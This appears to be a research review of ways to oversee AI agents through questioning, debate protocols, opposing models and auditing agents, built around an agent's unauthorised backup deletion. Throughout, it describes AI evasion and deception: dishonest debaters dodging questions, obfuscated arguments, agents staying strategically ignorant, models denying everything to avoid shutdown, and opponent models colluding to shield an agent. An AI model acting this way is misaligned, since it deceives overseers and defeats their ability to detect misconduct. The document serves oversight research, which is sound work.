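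As a simplified example, suppose the overseer knows that an agent deleted a backup and that half of such deletions are authorised. An agent with authorisation can prove it 90% of the time. If the deletion was unauthorised, an opposing model can prove it was unauthorised 30% of the time. Neither side can fake proof, and each keeps quiet about anything that hurts its case.

If neither side proves anything, the deletion was probably unauthorised, because an authorised agent would usually have shown its permission. The overseer should therefore rule against the agent. That ruling is wrong only when an authorised agent has no proof, which happens in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of cases. An overseer who investigates alone and finds the truth 60% of the time, whether or not the deletion was authorised, learns nothing from a failed search. They have to guess in the other 40% of cases and are wrong in half of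 those, which is 20% of all cases.

In this example, though, the opposing model doesn't improve the result. Without it, the overseer could simply require the agent to prove that it had permission and would still be wrong 5% of the time. An overseer can therefore get some of the benefit Shin credits to adversarial procedure by choosing questions that put the burden of proof on the agent. But the overseer must know which side is likely to have proof, and somebody must first have noticed the deletion.

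*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, makes a different argument, about how to get people to search for evidence. In their model, evidence may exist on each side of a question, and an employer can base investigators' pay only on the decision that follows. Evidence on one side alone changes the decision, but evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the decision unchanged. A single investigator rewarded for any change therefore has a reason to stop after searching one side.

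Suppose each search succeeds 60% of the time. An investigator who searches one side earns the reward 60% of the time. If they search both, they earn it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. No reward, however large, makes the second search worthwhile. The employer could instead hire two advocates and pay each when the decision goes their way. Each would win 24% of the time by searching and never by staying idle, so a large enough reward would make both of them work.

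If developers reward an AI reviewer for finding misconduct, it could have a similar problem. Once it had found the deletion, it would gain nothing by looking for a message authorising the deletion. But unlike the employers in the model, developers can build training jobs where they already know whether the agent misbehaved, and reward the reviewer for being right.

Other economic models favour opponents less clearly. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that each party produces its most favourable evidence and the court works from the difference, while a neutral investigator averages a sample. The parties are better informed but the investigator is unbiased, so neither procedure is always better. In Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, parties can distort evidence at a cost, and the better procedure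 again depends on the circumstances. At most one party testifies, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected.

### What cross-examination does to true answers

Experiments with children suggest that truthful witnesses do have something to fear from cross-examination, contrary to what lawyers often argue. Zajac and Hayne took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station and interviewed them six weeks later. Eight months after that, an interviewer imitated courtroom cross-examination by trying to talk each child out of four earlier yes-or-no answers, whether or not the answers were right. One challenge was, "I think someone just told you to say that."

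According to Zajac and colleagues' review, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and a third changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, and their final accuracy was no better than chance, even among children who had originally got everything right. In a repeat of the experiment, 9- and 10-year-olds changed fewer answers and corrected errors more readily, but still gave up 43% of their correct answers.

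The children still remembered what happened. In a later experiment, someone who had gone on the trip but had not interviewed the children asked them the original questions a week after the cross-examination, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. In another experiment, cross-examination and a repeat of the first interview both reduced accuracy, but cross-examination reduced it several times as much.

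Cross-examination can also make adult witnesses less accurate. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft and had a trainee barrister cross-examine them about four weeks later. The barrister knew which four points would help the client if the witness changed them. Under questioning, 73% of the witnesses changed at least one, and accuracy fell by 26%. The sample was small, and other studies of adults attribute more of the inaccuracy to confusing wording. Kebbell and Giles (2000) found that questions containing negatives and double negatives reduced accuracy, while leading questions did not.

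An overseer most needs to know whether cross-examination affects liars more than truthful witnesses. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, studied 149 children, including some whom adults had coached to make a false accusation or deny something they had seen. Children who had lied were more likely to tell the truth under cross-examination than in a second plain interview, but cross-examination also led truthful children to take back their accusations.

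Zajac, Irvine and colleagues (2016), in *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning*, found that cross-examination made coached liars more accurate and truthful children less accurate by about the same amount, and that the answers did not distinguish the two groups. By the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a change of story proves little if truthful witnesses change theirs as often as liars do.

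These experiments tested cross-examination in which the questioner attacks the witness's memory or honesty and offers a different story. They are much less relevant to a questioner who produces a record and asks the witness to explain it. An opposing model can ask about records in this way without attacking the witness or offering a different story.

### How agents differ from witnesses

Court questioning works partly because witnesses swear an oath and can go to prison for perjury. AI agents face no clear equivalent. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that lies, but there is little evidence that this prospect makes a model more honest under questioning, so overseers have to rely more on checking its answers.

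The familiar objection that adversarial courts favor the wealthier side is weaker for AI. In Demougin and Deffains's *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, the adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost, but what each side can spend on investigation depends mainly on its wealth, which can produce large inequalities. A developer that runs both the agent and the opposing model can give them equal computing power. But the agent may already know about the deletion while its opponent has to find it, and the developer can't remove that advantage as easily.

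Models can be suggestible, as children can, but for a different reason. Children defer to adults and may say whatever will end an unpleasant interview. Developers train models partly on people's approval of their answers, which can teach the models to agree with whoever is asking.

### Whether models give up true answers

Models abandon correct answers under pressure, some far more often than others. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine models factual questions and challenged each correct answer eight times. The challenges included "Are you sure?", an insult and a claim to be an expert, and none offered new evidence. GPT-OSS changed its answer at least once on about 5% of the questions it had got right. Claude 4.5 did so on 52%, although it later returned to the correct answer in about half of those cases.

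Suggesting a specific wrong answer, much as a leading question does, was the most or second most effective challenge for every model. Claims of expertise were the least effective on most models, but *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that appeals to authority worked best on its GPT model and emotional appeals worked best on its Llama model. An overseer can't assume that a tone that is safe with one agent is safe with another.

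In Parikh's *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a user pressed 60 models over four turns to accept a false claim, write something improper or endorse a bad plan. More capable and more recent models gave in less often. In six scenes added to test the first results, Anthropic's models gave in 7% of the time, OpenAI's 38% and Meta's 58%, though a single turn in one scene accounted for most of the difference between developers.

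A challenge can also improve an answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after each multiple-choice answer, right or wrong. When allowed a full reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which raised its overall accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. When limited to very short replies, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and the gain disappeared.

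Lee shows that challenging every answer improves accuracy when the model's original accuracy is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects when challenged and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B this threshold is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%. If the same rates applied to an agent that was right 90% of the time, challenging everything would lower its accuracy by about eight points. However, the model's wrong answers were honest mistakes, and an agent that is lying may be much less likely to correct itself.

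An apology is a poor sign that a model has changed its answer. Another of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its full replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet it abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers on the same questions. A model can also change its stated answer while its written reasoning still reaches the right one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found this in about half of the cases where Qwen3-32B first gave up a correct answer on two sets of multiple-choice questions. An overseer who can read an agent's reasoning should therefore compare it with any admission the agent makes under pressure.

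Withdrawing the pressure may not undo its effects. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) repeatedly urged seven models to accept a wrong answer, then tried to restore their original behaviour, testing each model on two sets of questions. Having the user take back the claim, or asking the model to check itself, fully worked in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Deleting the conversation that contained the pressure worked in all 14. The cross-examined children recovered with a new interviewer and plain questions, but a model may also need the earlier conversation deleted.

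Models sometimes confess to things they have not done, which is a more direct problem for interrogation. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about traits, such as inventing citations, that researchers had trained into other models. Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to four of these traits in 17.5% to 20% of answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted flaw gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, and most of the details followed from the question.

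A leading question is therefore safest when it concerns a fact that the overseer can check. For anything else, the overseer could put opposite versions of the question to separate copies of the agent to test whether the wording is producing the answer. One copy would be asked "You had permission to delete old backups, didn't you?" and another "You didn't have permission to delete old backups, did you?" If both copies agree with the questioner, the overseer should disregard their answers and look for the instruction itself.

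## When an opposing model chooses the questions

Before language models could argue well enough to test, researchers at OpenAI used people in their place. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates from late 2019 in which two people who understood a physics puzzle argued about it before a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong answer and was free to mislead.

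The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. When both sides could write whatever they liked, the debates did not work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. One reason was that the dishonest debaters were good at avoiding questions.

### How the dishonest debaters got away

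Dishonest debaters ignored some questions, pretended to misunderstand others, or complained that a question was too vague. In a debate about melting icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, suggested one possible meaning, and then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities.

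That reply doesn't look like a refusal, and it gave the honest debater a question to answer. Judges struggled to track which objections each side had dealt with, and debaters often just repeated the most persuasive parts of their arguments.

A dishonest debater could also break the puzzle down in a misleading way, then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked such an argument than when they also made their own. The database agent's report could mislead in the same way because it is all about the new server. An opposing model that only looks for flaws in the report may never ask about the old backups, so it should also write its own account of the job from the log.

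### Narrowing the dispute

The team's first fix was to make each round of a debate narrower than the one before. Both debaters write arguments of two to four claims and object to each other's arguments. Each debater then concedes or contests the objections to their own argument, and the next round is only about one of the contested objections. The judge decides the debate based on the last round, which should be about one very specific claim.

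A debate about the database job might start with whether the agent acted properly, narrow to whether it destroyed anything that existed beforehand, and end with what it deleted at step 612. The judge then needs to check only one record, much as the judge in a debate about a circuit needs to read only log₂(size) + 3 bits.

Narrowing also worsened the problem of ambiguity. Debaters had 250 characters for each argument, and a dishonest one could exploit words with two meanings. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air inside it, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater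 could respond to an attack on either half of the argument by switching to the meaning that made that half true.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The second repair lets the opponent question saved copies of the debater, as an overseer can. After a debater makes a claim, its opponent can ask a copy saved at that moment what the claim meant. The copy has no access to the later debate and can't communicate with the debater. Barnes told the interviewer Daniel Filan that this made the team's approach feel much more promising, because it forces a debater to have a consistent story.

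In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" referred to the ice alone or the ice and the air. If the copy says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The trick depends on choosing a meaning after seeing which half is under attack, and the copy hasn't seen that.

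A copy could still refuse to choose. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question to meet its objections and then, if it still won't answer, showing the judge the refusal. They also argue that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later. An overseer could adopt this rule for agents. If the database agent won't say whether it changed the backup store, the overseer should disregard any statement in its report that depends on the answer. Evading the question then weakens the agent's report, but the overseer doesn't have to treat the non-answer as proof of guilt.

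Suppose the agent reports, "I removed storage that the move had made redundant, and no data was lost." The opposing model could ask a copy of the agent, saved just after the report, whether the "redundant" storage included files that existed before the job. If the copy says yes, the opponent can challenge the claim that no data was lost. If it says no, the opponent can point to step 612 and ask why the report doesn't mention it. The agent has to write its report before it knows which challenge the opponent will make.

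The human debates are weak evidence for this technique because nobody can copy a person. The team instead asked debaters to play in good faith. When a debater gave an answer their opponent hadn't expected, the two went back to that round, fixed the answer, and replayed the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues report that questioning copies seemed to help in practical examples, but they don't give a success rate. They had not tried a second version, in which each debater would have a partner who left the room and later answered for them.

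### Who made which choice

The 2019 rules did not give the questioner full control of the questioning:

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Wording of a question | The questioning debater, in up to 200 characters |
| Which earlier statement to ask about | The questioning debater |
| How often to ask, and which answer to show | The questioning debater, with about ten attempts |
| Which objections to contest | The debater whose argument was under attack |
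| Which contested point to debate next | The dishonest debater, as a worst case |
| When to stop | The rules, at a set depth or when no contested objection remained |

The team let the dishonest debater pick the next point as a deliberately harsh test. They had not settled who should choose, and a design that works when the dishonest debater chooses should also work when the honest one does. In a later version, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose. Without this penalty, a dishonest debater could prevent the debate from ending by repeatedly returning to the same question.

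### Why copies help in theory

Earlier work showed that perfect debaters can lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory. Barnes and colleagues state that questioning copies extends this to NEXP, which contains problems where the proof of a "yes" answer may be far too long for anyone to read. NEXP includes all of PSPACE and, most researchers believe, much more.

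A map-colouring example shows where the extra power comes from. A debater might claim to have coloured a map that has more countries than anyone could list, using three colours and giving no two neighbours the same one. If a single debater hears every question, it can name any colour for one country and a different one for its neighbour, without having coloured anything. Two separate copies can't coordinate their answers this way. If the map can't be coloured with three colours, any answers the copies settle on in advance must give some pair of neighbours the same colour. An opponent who knows which pair can ask one copy about each country.

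In that example, the judge can reject a claim about a map that would fill a library by reading just two colours. But the opponent has to know which pair to ask about, and the proof assumes unlimited computing power and that each debater knows everything the other knows. Any real opposing model would fall far short of these assumptions.

### When every copy says no

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) tested real models in a guessing game. The model secretly chose an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and wrote its choice in a separate field of every reply. After a few general questions, the researchers copied the conversation and asked each copy about a different object. An honest model would say yes in exactly one copy.

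When the researchers gave only the basic rules, none of the three models ever denied every object. Telling the models that a "yes" to the right object would lose them the game raised the rate to at most 1.3%. When the researchers also said that losing would mean immediate shutdown, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 27%, while GPT-4o never did. The researchers had turned off random variation in the answers, so chance doesn't explain the denials. But these are older models, and the game was artificial and gave them an obvious reason to avoid saying yes.

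If a file is missing from the backup store and the opposing model asks every copy of the agent whether the agent deleted it, unanimous denials tell the overseer little. In Marioriyad and colleagues' design, each copy gets a different question, and one of the answers has to be yes. The opposing model could ask separate copies whether the agent deleted the file, whether a script the agent started deleted it, whether somebody else deleted it during the job, and whether it was missing beforehand. If these questions cover every possibility and every copy says no, at least one answer is false. An honest agent that doesn't know can avoid the contradiction by saying so.

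### Flaws that neither side can find

The opponent must also be able to find the flaw it wants to ask about. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they call obfuscated arguments, in which a false argument has many steps, only a few are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. A quick test can show that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who claims it has none can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can then split each range again, and the honest one still won't be able to tell which claims are false.

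If one step among 1,024 is false, an opponent that has to guess which half to pursue ten times in a row will reach it about 0.1% of the time, which is no better than picking one step at random.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge might accept that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. But they believe they could build similar arguments for all the physics puzzles they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would support their answer and has about an even chance of being true even if that answer is wrong. They defend it with another such claim, and so on. Eventually they either reach a claim that is true or accumulate enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

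Barnes ran into a related problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But another argument used Bernoulli's principle, a law relating a fluid's speed and pressure, to conclude that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she couldn't say what was wrong with that argument.

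The judge can't reject a long argument just because the opponent suspects a flaw but can't locate it, since a dishonest opponent can say the same about a true argument. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was over whether it was nearly certain or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

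Obfuscation wouldn't protect the database agent if it knew it had deleted the backup, because an opponent with the same knowledge could ask directly about step 612. But an agent could avoid finding out what its own script had deleted, present its work as hundreds of claims it had never checked, and truthfully say it didn't know of any error. Deliberately staying ignorant in this way would be a form of strategic non-answering.

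### Winning by being unsure

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent can win without finding the flaw. One model, the prover Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains points if Bob is wrong in the direction she predicted and loses points if she has the direction wrong.

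Suppose Alice claims that a program works and splits this into ten claims, one for each part of the program. One part has a bug, and neither model knows which. Bob says that the program almost certainly doesn't work, but that each part is 90% likely to be sound. These estimates are consistent, because he expects exactly one bug. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points if the part is sound and loses 0.9 if it isn't. Her average gain is

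0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice gains nothing by hiding the bug among ten parts, even though Bob never finds it. In ordinary debate, he would probably have picked a sound part and lost.

Suppose that all ten parts are sound and Bob gives the same estimates dishonestly. Alice can pick any part and gain 0.1 points. With 1,000 parts, however, Bob could spread his doubt across them so that each estimate was wrong by only 0.001, and Alice would gain almost nothing by exposing one. The protocol compensates by increasing the points at stake in every round, but the increase has to match how sensitive Alice's argument is to small errors.

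*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* measures this sensitivity with a number ρ. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument is stable when ρ is small. In the paper's example, the claim is that most published studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. The value of ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to undo the majority.

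By this measure, the database job is very unstable. The job was proper only if all 1,000 steps were allowed. A 0.1% chance that each step is bad can add up to certainty that at least one is, so ρ is 1,000. Repeatedly splitting the job in half doesn't help, because each split can double the error, and ten splits can multiply it by 1,024. A job that one hidden deletion makes improper is therefore close to the worst case for this protocol.

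The protocol errs towards rejecting unstable arguments. Bob can still avoid losing on average to a false argument, so the main effect of instability is that the overseer rejects some true ones. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if she splits each claim into a few parts, but the paper's bound on his computation grows more than eightfold with each extra part. The first version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

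Bob also lets Alice, who is being questioned, choose every point to examine, though opponents normally have that choice. This is safe only because Bob has committed to a probability for every claim and Alice gains nothing by steering the debate towards a claim where his estimate is right.

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the proofs but said she did not think the protocol solved her original examples of obfuscation. It remains unclear how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a claim has one if enough independent pieces of evidence support it, but the judge would need a reason to believe the evidence is independent.

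*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes a failed attempt to train models with this protocol, using small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main experiment, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

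Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn. The models' weakness is at least as likely an explanation, since the largest had 8 billion parameters and most of the work used one with 1 billion. The researchers also didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

### Auditors that question other models

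An opposing model can also ask questions outside a debate. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues had one language model cross-examine another about its claims, looking for contradictions in order to catch factual errors. More recently, developers have built auditing agents that search for behaviour a model may be hiding.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced an investigator that can chat with a model and analyse its training data and internal workings. On a model that researchers had given a hidden goal, the investigator succeeded in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. An opposing model that usually fails can therefore still be useful if an overseer can run it many times.

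With Petri, Anthropic's best-known auditing tool, a researcher describes something to investigate, and an auditor model invents a situation, plays the user, and talks to the model under test. A judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions and brought out behaviour such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs has run Petri's development since May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

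Petri's auditor has even more freedom than the questioners in the 2019 debates because it can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces a standard instruction for the auditor to "use retry liberally" when the model declines to go along with a user's destructive plans.

Petri mostly tests what a model might do in an invented situation. An overseer who wants to know what an agent did in a real situation needs different questions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that invented situations can also contain inconsistencies that reveal to the model that it is being tested. The paper's method starts from a transcript of a real coding session, which is closer to questioning an agent about a finished job.

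### How often auditors succeed

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of auditors. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending every investigation with ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

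| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of earlier Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Two of these tools made the auditor worse. Auditors that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of those auditors used their questions to test suspicions from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The version steered towards honesty often reported faults that the model didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads. An overseer should be careful about giving an opposing model a list of suspicions, because the opposing model may stop looking for anything else.

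Success also depended heavily on the model's training. The helper's texts worked 87% of the time on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest group had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, auditors succeeded 22% of the time on average across the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An agent that had learned to conceal its actions might well resemble the hardest group.

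Readers can infer little about false alarms from these success rates. Every model had a planted behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues couldn't measure how often an auditor reports one in a model that has none. An investigation can also count as successful when nine of its ten guesses are wrong. That is acceptable if somebody checks each guess, but an overseer who treated all ten as findings would often be wrong.

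### An opponent that knows too little

An auditor that can only chat is in much the same position as a human overseer, although it can ask many more questions. Such an auditor resembles the uninformed party in the courtroom experiment by Block, Parker and their colleagues, where a judge's questions revealed more.

Debate theory also calls for an informed opponent. A reader asked Irving what happens when the prover knows where a flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two need to be the same model or similar ones. If the opponent can also see the agent's reasoning or the material it worked from, he doesn't expect the agent to be able to hide things from it. He expects this to fail if the agent is stronger than the opponent or very different from it.

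An overseer should let the opposing model search the database agent's full log and written reasoning, as well as the storage provider's records, before it asks anything. If the model had only the agent's report, it would probably ask about the new server.

### An opponent that protects the agent

Making the opponent more like the agent creates another risk, because two copies of one model may share an interest in hiding what the agent did. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model might withhold a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to know about the argument. The paper says this could undermine training but doesn't report a case of it. The opponent could protect the agent without communicating with it, just by asking about something else.

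Barnes made the same point to Filan when she said that winning a debate is evidence for an answer only if the opponent raises all the relevant criticisms. Suppose 10% of agents are hiding something, and an honest opponent would find it 90% of the time and never accuse an innocent agent. If it finds nothing, the probability of guilt falls to about 1%. But if there is a one in five chance that the opponent would protect a guilty agent, the probability falls only to

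0.10 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.10 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) + 0.90) = 0.028 / 0.928 ≈ 3%.

A fairly small chance of collusion nearly triples the remaining risk, and making the opponent more skilled can't bring that risk below about 2%.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a way to check during training whether the opponent is holding back. Developers could keep the agent fixed and train the opponent further to beat it. If the agent's reward barely falls, the opponent was probably not holding back much. But the check works only if the extra training stops the opponent from holding back, and a model determined to hold back might continue.

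An overseer could also plant faults in test jobs and count how many the opponent reports. The planted faults have to look like real misconduct, because a colluding opponent that could tell the two apart could pass by reporting only the planted ones. An opponent from another developer should be less likely to share the agent's aims, though it may also understand the agent less well. Random checks remain useful with any of these precautions because they don't depend on the opponent.

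### An opponent that asks unfair questions

Rewarding an opponent for exposing faults can also make it too aggressive. If the opponent is rewarded whenever the agent fails to answer, it will do best by asking questions that no honest agent could answer. A reader of Barnes and colleagues' write-up raised a version of this problem, in which a debater asks something so obscure and irrelevant that an honest debater and its copy would answer differently.

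Models can learn to find such questions. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that draw a chosen behaviour out of another model. These models had an 85% success rate at making the other model state falsehoods. This is useful for finding a model's weaknesses, but in an interrogation, a questioner this good at eliciting false statements could make an innocent agent look like a liar.

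An opposing model can more easily make an honest agent seem to contradict itself if it can ask each question ten times. Suppose an honest agent gives a stray answer 5% of the time. If the opponent can ask ten copies of the agent and show the judge any two answers that conflict, it has about a 40% chance of finding a stray one. The judge should instead see all ten answers and count a contradiction only if each version appears at least three times. An honest agent would then appear to contradict itself about 1% of the time, while an agent that chose at random between two stories would do so 89% of the time.

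## Experiments with one questioned expert and with two opposed experts

An opposing model is worth its risks only if overseers reach better verdicts with its help than by questioning the agent without it. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by comparing debate with consultancy, where a judge questions a single expert who may be defending the wrong answer. Judges have usually reached better verdicts with debate. But these results are weaker evidence about who should choose the questions, because the debaters mostly argued and could rarely question each other.

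### People as experts

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people as the experts, most of them from New York University's debate team. The experts could read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge, who had not read it, had to choose between two answers to a hard question about it. In a debate, a different expert defended each answer. In a consultancy, a single expert defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and could write twice as much per round to make up for the missing opponent.

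In both formats, judges could question the experts and decided when to stop. Experts could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Judges earned a higher score for giving the right answer a high probability and lost a little of it each time they asked for another round. The average consultancy judge would have scored higher by calling the two answers equally likely at the start and asking no questions. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

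In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Such a consultant could quote passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and leave out the passage that refuted it, much as the database agent reports the tests that passed and omits step 612. Some judges drew out the missing evidence with careful questions, but they had to work out what to ask without help.

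In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their mind. Better debaters and a rule requiring one more round might prevent many of these errors, whereas more skilled consultants would probably hide evidence even better.

The results with GPT-4 as the expert fit this explanation. Judges were right about as often in its debates (78%) as in its consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was a poor liar at the time, and judges of its consultancies chose correctly more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Consultancy therefore looked as good as debate only while the consultant was bad at deception.

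The evidence from the human experts is not especially strong. The ten-point difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and Michael and colleagues added consultancies partway through the project, so the two formats had slightly different participants.

### Changing who asks

Soon afterwards, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) presented the most direct comparison of questioners so far. The experiment used similar stories and 21 human judges, but GPT-4-Turbo played the experts. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that a model rated most persuasive.

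Each format had two versions. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript and gave a verdict. GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant, but nobody had questioned the debaters. In the interactive version, the human judge asked the questions in both formats.

Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate in debates whether or not they could ask questions. In consultancies, they found no significant difference in accuracy between having GPT-4-Turbo question the consultant and having the judges do it. Across both versions of each format, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

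The experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for either questioner. It collected 953 judgements, or about 240 for each version of each format. By a standard formula, an experiment that will detect a rise from 78% to 83% four times out of five needs about

7.84 × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.05² ≈ 980

judgements in each group. About 220 are enough to detect a rise to 88%, so Khan and colleagues had a good chance of noticing a ten-point difference between questioners but not a five-point one. The formula also treats every judgement as independent, which is generous when the same judges and stories keep coming up.

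Neither the model nor the person asking questions had read the story, which is a further limit. They did about equally well, but the comparison does not show how a questioner who had read it would have done.

The judges' mistakes look much like those in the earlier experiment. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge could not extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. When no contrary evidence turned up, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. In debates, the most common problem was that the debater defending the right answer chose poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of errors.

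Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, with models as judges. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. An overseer who relies on their own questions could therefore get worse results with each new generation of agents, even if the questions worked well at first.

### Whether the judge's questions help

Results are mixed on whether judges do better when they can ask more questions, as they should if their questions are useful. Khan and colleagues, using models as judges, found that extending consultancies to as many as six rounds raised accuracy and made consultants with the wrong answer less convincing. They suggest that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues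 (2024) found that cutting consultancies from three rounds to one had no significant effect across a wider range of tasks.

A newer test compared one expert's argument with and without questions. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, wanted to measure how much an arrangement rewards an expert for telling the truth. Their measure, the agent score difference, is

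log(probability the judge gives the true answer when the expert argues for it) − log(probability the judge gives the false answer when the expert argues for that).

Suppose a judge is 80% confident in the correct answer after the expert argues for it, but 60% confident in a false answer after the expert argues for that one instead. Using natural logarithms, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. If the difference were zero, the expert would persuade the judge just as well by lying. The researchers' experiments used a related score that stays finite when a probability is zero.

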